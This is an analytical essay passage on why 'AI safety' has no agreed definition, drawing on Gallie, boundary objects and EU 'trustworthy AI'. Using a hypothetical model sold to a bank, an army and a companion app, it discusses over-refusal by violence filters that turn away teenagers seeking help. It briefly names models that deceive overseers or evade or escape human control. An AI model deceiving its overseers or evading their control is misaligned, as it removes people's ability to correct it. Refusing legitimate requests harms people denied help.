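If the developer trains the model to refuse any conversation about violence, the bank is barely affected. Occasionally a customer will write that a violent partner has taken her card, and an employee can take over the chat. For the army, the refusal makes the system useless, and dangerous if troops under fire are waiting for an answer. In the companion app, the refusal can prevent harm when a teenager wants advice on attacking a school, but it can cause harm when a teenager wants to tell somebody about being hit at home.

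### Safety belongs to a use

One explanation is that a model is not safe or unsafe in itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that building a model nobody can misuse is like building a computer nobody can use for bad things. The table supports their argument, because the model is the same in all three columns but no single judgment of its refusals holds across them.

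Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the product or its setting. The table supports this too, since none of the three customers wants a model that deceives the people in charge of it, and the developer could fix that fault once for all three.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the two kinds of work separate names. Engineers assess "downstream" safety in a context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety concerns dangers beyond any one application, and the paper's examples include a model that evades human control and one that explains how to make bombs. Even some "upstream" dangers depend on the use, however. In the table, evading control is bad in every column, but bomb-making instructions,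 which are bad in the app and at the bank, might be useful to an army's bomb-disposal trainees.

A bigger gap in this explanation is that people could have agreed on one definition and filled in the details for each use. Ladders and heaters also have many uses, and nobody concludes that "safe" can't be defined for them. The engineers' definition, freedom from intolerable risk, fits all three columns of the table. The variety of uses does explain why no single test could certify the model.

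### Same facts, different verdicts

Another explanation is that the acceptable error rate is a value judgement. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 1,000. At a bank where it gives a million answers a year, that means about 1,000 mistakes, most of which the bank can put right with a correction or refund. If an army asks the model whether each of 1,000 buildings is a military target, the model will make about one serious mistake, which may be to label a school as a target.

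Those verdicts differ partly because the uses differ, but people can make different value judgements even about a single use. Suppose two parents advise the companion app on its violence filter. A strict setting would stop 50 dangerous conversations a year and turn away 400 teenagers who need help, while a looser one would stop 30 and turn away 100. Both parents accept these figures, but one prefers the strict setting and the other the looser one. More testing won't settle their disagreement, and they have no official figure to consult because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, society has not accepted any risk tolerances for AI.

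People disagree about thresholds even in fields where the definition is stable. The Canadian Dam Association tolerates a risk of death 1,000 times higher than the US nuclear regulator does, yet engineers in both industries can still mean the same thing by "risk". Value judgements explain why two people who share a definition disagree about whether an app is safe, but not why people disagree about the definition itself.

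### A word worth having

People argue over the definition partly because calling something "safe" praises it. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described what he called persuasive definition, in which a speaker changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from a French research laboratory, gives Stevenson's example. Two people discuss a friend who has little education and rarely mentions books, and one says he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and calls him a man of far deeper culture than many. The second speaker does not dispute the friend's lack of education, but uses "culture" to praise qualities he does have.

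The companion app's seller could do the same by saying that true safety means never leaving a lonely teenager without an answer. Kamala Harris and the Trump administration both did something similar with the alarming word "existential". Persuasive definitions can be honest. Stevenson thought people could use them unconsciously, and a new definition may draw attention to a neglected harm.

If this explanation is right, people should dispute the definition most where buyers are least able to check a product themselves. The bank can write its own requirements into a contract and send an auditor to check them, so it has little reason to care who defines "safe". A parent looking at an app store has much less information, so the seller gains more from being able to call the app "safe".

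Stevenson's account leaves open whether such a dispute could ever end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that some such disputes can't end, even among reasonable people. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He imagined a game like skittles, with no points and no umpires, in which one team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. Nobody can prove them wrong, but they can argue their case, and a wavering supporter may have a good reason to change sides after watching another team play well.

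Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept. "AI safety" meets some of them easily:

| Condition | Does "AI safety" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term praises an achievement | Mostly, though some politicians use it dismissively |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes |
| People can rank those parts differently | Yes. A bank may put privacy first and an army reliability |
| Circumstances can change the achievement in ways nobody can predict | Yes |
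| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and understands something of their criteria | Specialists do, but many customers probably don't |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly improves the achievement | Unproven |

The organisations that write definitions of AI safety keep revising them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy, from July 2026, and a Chinese AI Safety Governance Framework whose third version replaced the second after a year.

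The original example matters most. Gallie added it to answer the objection that the teams may not be playing the same game. If they all learned by imitating one great team of the past, they are at least competing to do the same thing well. Otherwise, "the champions" is a confused term for several different achievements. For democracy, Gallie's example was a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution.

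Aviation is the best candidate for a shared model of AI safety, since OpenAI and its critics both treat it as a model of rigour, but it doesn't cover every risk that AI raises. Airliners aren't designed to act as companions to teenagers or to choose whom to kill, and no aircraft could do what people who fear superintelligence want to prevent. Guo and Zhang go further and deny that the EU, the United States and China share any reference object when they regulate AI, though their word counts are weak support for this.

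Gallie applied the condition loosely. For art, he accepted several independent traditions instead of one. By that standard, a general tradition of protecting people from dangerous machines might be enough, but then it is hard to think of a word that would fail the condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which applies Gallie's idea to "artificial general intelligence", also leaves open whether the rival groups recognise a shared example.

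As for the last condition, there are signs that competition has helped. Google DeepMind and OpenAI now describe safety cases that look more like the engineers' version than the ones Khlaaf and Myers West criticised, although nobody has shown that the criticism caused the change. Gallie also warned that a contest could do more harm than good, for example by causing "savage political cleavages".

"AI safety" is certainly contested, but probably not *essentially* contested in Gallie's full sense. If the dispute is essential, people should expect it to continue and try to argue better, but if the term merely covers several concepts, they should separate those concepts.

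Gallie hoped that people who saw a contest as permanent would come to value their rivals' criticism, but he recognised that some might give up on persuasion and try to get rid of their opponents instead. In 2025, NIST deleted "AI safety" from the guidance for an institute's scientists. Whatever the reason, this is a mild example of the second approach.

### Cooperation without agreement

A vague word can also survive because it is useful. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the early years of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, needed help from other scientists, amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators, who wanted different things. A collector could enjoy finding the same kind of bird that a hired hand caught for money and Grinnell used to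 study how species form.

Star and Griesemer called things like these birds "boundary objects". Such an object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. The groups could therefore work together without agreeing on what the object was for.

*Contesting AI Safety*, by Victor Zhenyi Wang in Tech Policy Press, applies the idea to AI safety. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological security. Wang also describes how American restrictions on advanced chips, which mostly concerned competition with China, became a safety measure for people who wanted to slow the spread of the most powerful AI. These people and those concerned with competition could support the same policy for different reasons. But Wang thinks the shared word "safety" concealed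 a trade-off, since worsening relations with China might increase the danger of catastrophe as much as reduce it.

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to boundary objects and also to Grinnell's standard methods, which set exact rules for collecting and preserving specimens. Star later complained that many writers had kept the flexibility and forgotten the rest of the original account. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a study of AI regulation, likewise says that a boundary object needs a robust shared core.

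The word "safety" has no shared core across the three customers in the table. The bank and the army could both use the word in a press release, but neither could use the other's results. The model itself is a better candidate for a shared core. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* observes that the same AI system can be something for engineers to build, lawyers to assess and managers to run. A detailed report on how often the model invents facts would also qualify, because all three customers could use it and draw their own conclusions.

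Whether the groups know that they disagree also matters. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) describes "counterfeit" boundary objects, words that each group wrongly believes the others understand in the same way. The paper is about psychological terms for AI, such as "trust" and "memory", but the distinction is also useful for "safety". Diplomats who sign a vague declaration usually know that it is vague, but a parent who reads that a company has a large safety team may assume that its members spend their time protecting children.

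A vague word is useful, which explains why the Singapore research agenda could put mental health and loss of control under one heading. That vagueness doesn't help the start-up choose a filter setting, because someone has to say exactly what the filter is for.

### "Trustworthy AI" in Europe

European officials have already been through a similar process with "trustworthy AI". In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines which said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (Stamboliev and Christiaens, 2024) examines the guidelines using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different demands can unite behind it. For example, some environmentalists take "sustainability" to mean investment in energy-saving technology,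 while others take it to mean using much less energy, and both groups can campaign for it together.

Stamboliev and Christiaens think "trustworthy" united the group's 51 members because companies could read it as a call for robust products and ethicists as a call for moral limits. But they argue that the coalition was unequal, and that industry's reading prevailed whenever the text became specific. The guidelines assumed that AI would spread, which left ethicists to deal with the consequences. They discussed conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. The questions for assessing a system were voluntary, and phrases such as "your data sets" suggest that the group wrote them for managers rather than customers.

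The comparison with "AI safety" is useful up to a point. In both cases a term of praise held a coalition together, and when it was time to act, somebody's interpretation supplied the missing detail. But a single committee gave "trustworthy AI" its role in one document, and Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that their reading of that document is partial. No single group gave "AI safety" its role, and engineers had a working definition of "safe" long before AI companies used the word. Rival groups also openly dispute what "AI safety" means, which makes it closer to what Laclau called a "floating signifier", a term that opposing camps compete to define.

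The finding about industry doesn't apply to all three customers either. A developer may dominate a start-up that depends on its model, but a large bank can negotiate, and the Pentagon excluded a supplier that refused its terms. The party with the most power in each relationship is likely to fill the gap, and that isn't always the AI company.

A vague term can still lead to something more exact. The expert group had no authority to write binding rules, but its guidelines helped inspire the EU's AI Act, which contains many.

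### One broad definition

One proposed remedy is to agree on a single broad definition, such as the one in *What Is AI Safety?*, which covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Nobody could then use the label to exclude bias researchers, or people who worry about catastrophe, from a government panel. But the definition is so broad that the start-up, the bank and the army could all accept it without changing anything they do.

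President Biden's broad definition for national security lasted only 19 months. China's rules on *anquan* are also broad, and providers have to follow them because the government enforces them. *Boundary Objects*, an online essay, notes that Star and Griesemer contrasted boundary objects with methods such as "imperialist imposition of representation, coercion, silencing, and fragmentation". A single definition may well have to be imposed to some degree to survive, and whoever imposes it can expand it, as Chinese officials did by including criticism of socialism.

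### Separate, narrower words

People could instead use a different term for each problem. Lin and colleagues, for example, would reserve "AI safety" for unintended harm and "AI security" for deliberate attacks. This is the obvious solution if Gallie's sixth condition is not met.

Narrower terms work well where an organisation can tell its staff to use them. The American armed forces have one document for mishaps and another for unintended attacks, so an engineer usually knows which kind of safety a form refers to. NIST also separates safety from security, privacy and fairness.

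The main problem is that some harms don't fit clearly under either "safety" or "security". Suppose a teenager tells a companion app that he is writing a novel and gets it to describe a knife attack in detail. He tricked the filter on purpose, which suggests a security problem, but he meant no harm and the description gave him nightmares, which suggests a safety problem. The safety and security teams could each reasonably leave the case to the other.

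New words also change their meaning, as "alignment" did. Bristow and colleagues point out that a system aligned in one context may not be aligned in another, so the meaning of a replacement word would still depend on its use. They also object to reserving "safety" for extinction, because that implies biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Since the word "safety" brings attention and money, any group that has to give it up will probably resist. The distinction between safety and security would also need a longer explanation in Chinese, German or Spanish.

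### Saying what the claim covers

The remaining option is to leave "safety" undefined and require anyone who claims a system is safe to state the harm, the use, the threshold and the judge. The companion app's seller might then say, "When a user aged 13 to 17 describes a plan for suicide, the app fails to offer a helpline less than once in 1,000 conversations, according to an outside auditor." A parent can see that the claim doesn't cover dependence or lost sleep. A critic can object that one failure in 1,000 is too many, without first arguing about what "safety" means.

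This rule would suit people who expect the dispute over the word's meaning to continue, because they wouldn't have to settle it. It would also be expensive. To be 95% confident of the seller's figure, the auditor would need about 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, and might have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model. The army would want to keep its figures secret. For a harm as rare as a model escaping its developer's control, any number might be little better than a guess, and a precise-looking one could mislead people more than saying "we don't know".

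Companies have another reason to avoid numbers, because a customer's lawyer can use a broken numerical promise in court. But the states suing OpenAI over its safety claims show that vague promises carry legal risk too.

Parts of the rule already exist. A safety case has to name a use and a setting. Chinese regulators have come closer to the full rule for chatbots by publishing a list of risks and pass marks for refusals. Their document explains what a pass means, and it shows that some of the questions a chatbot must refuse are about politics.
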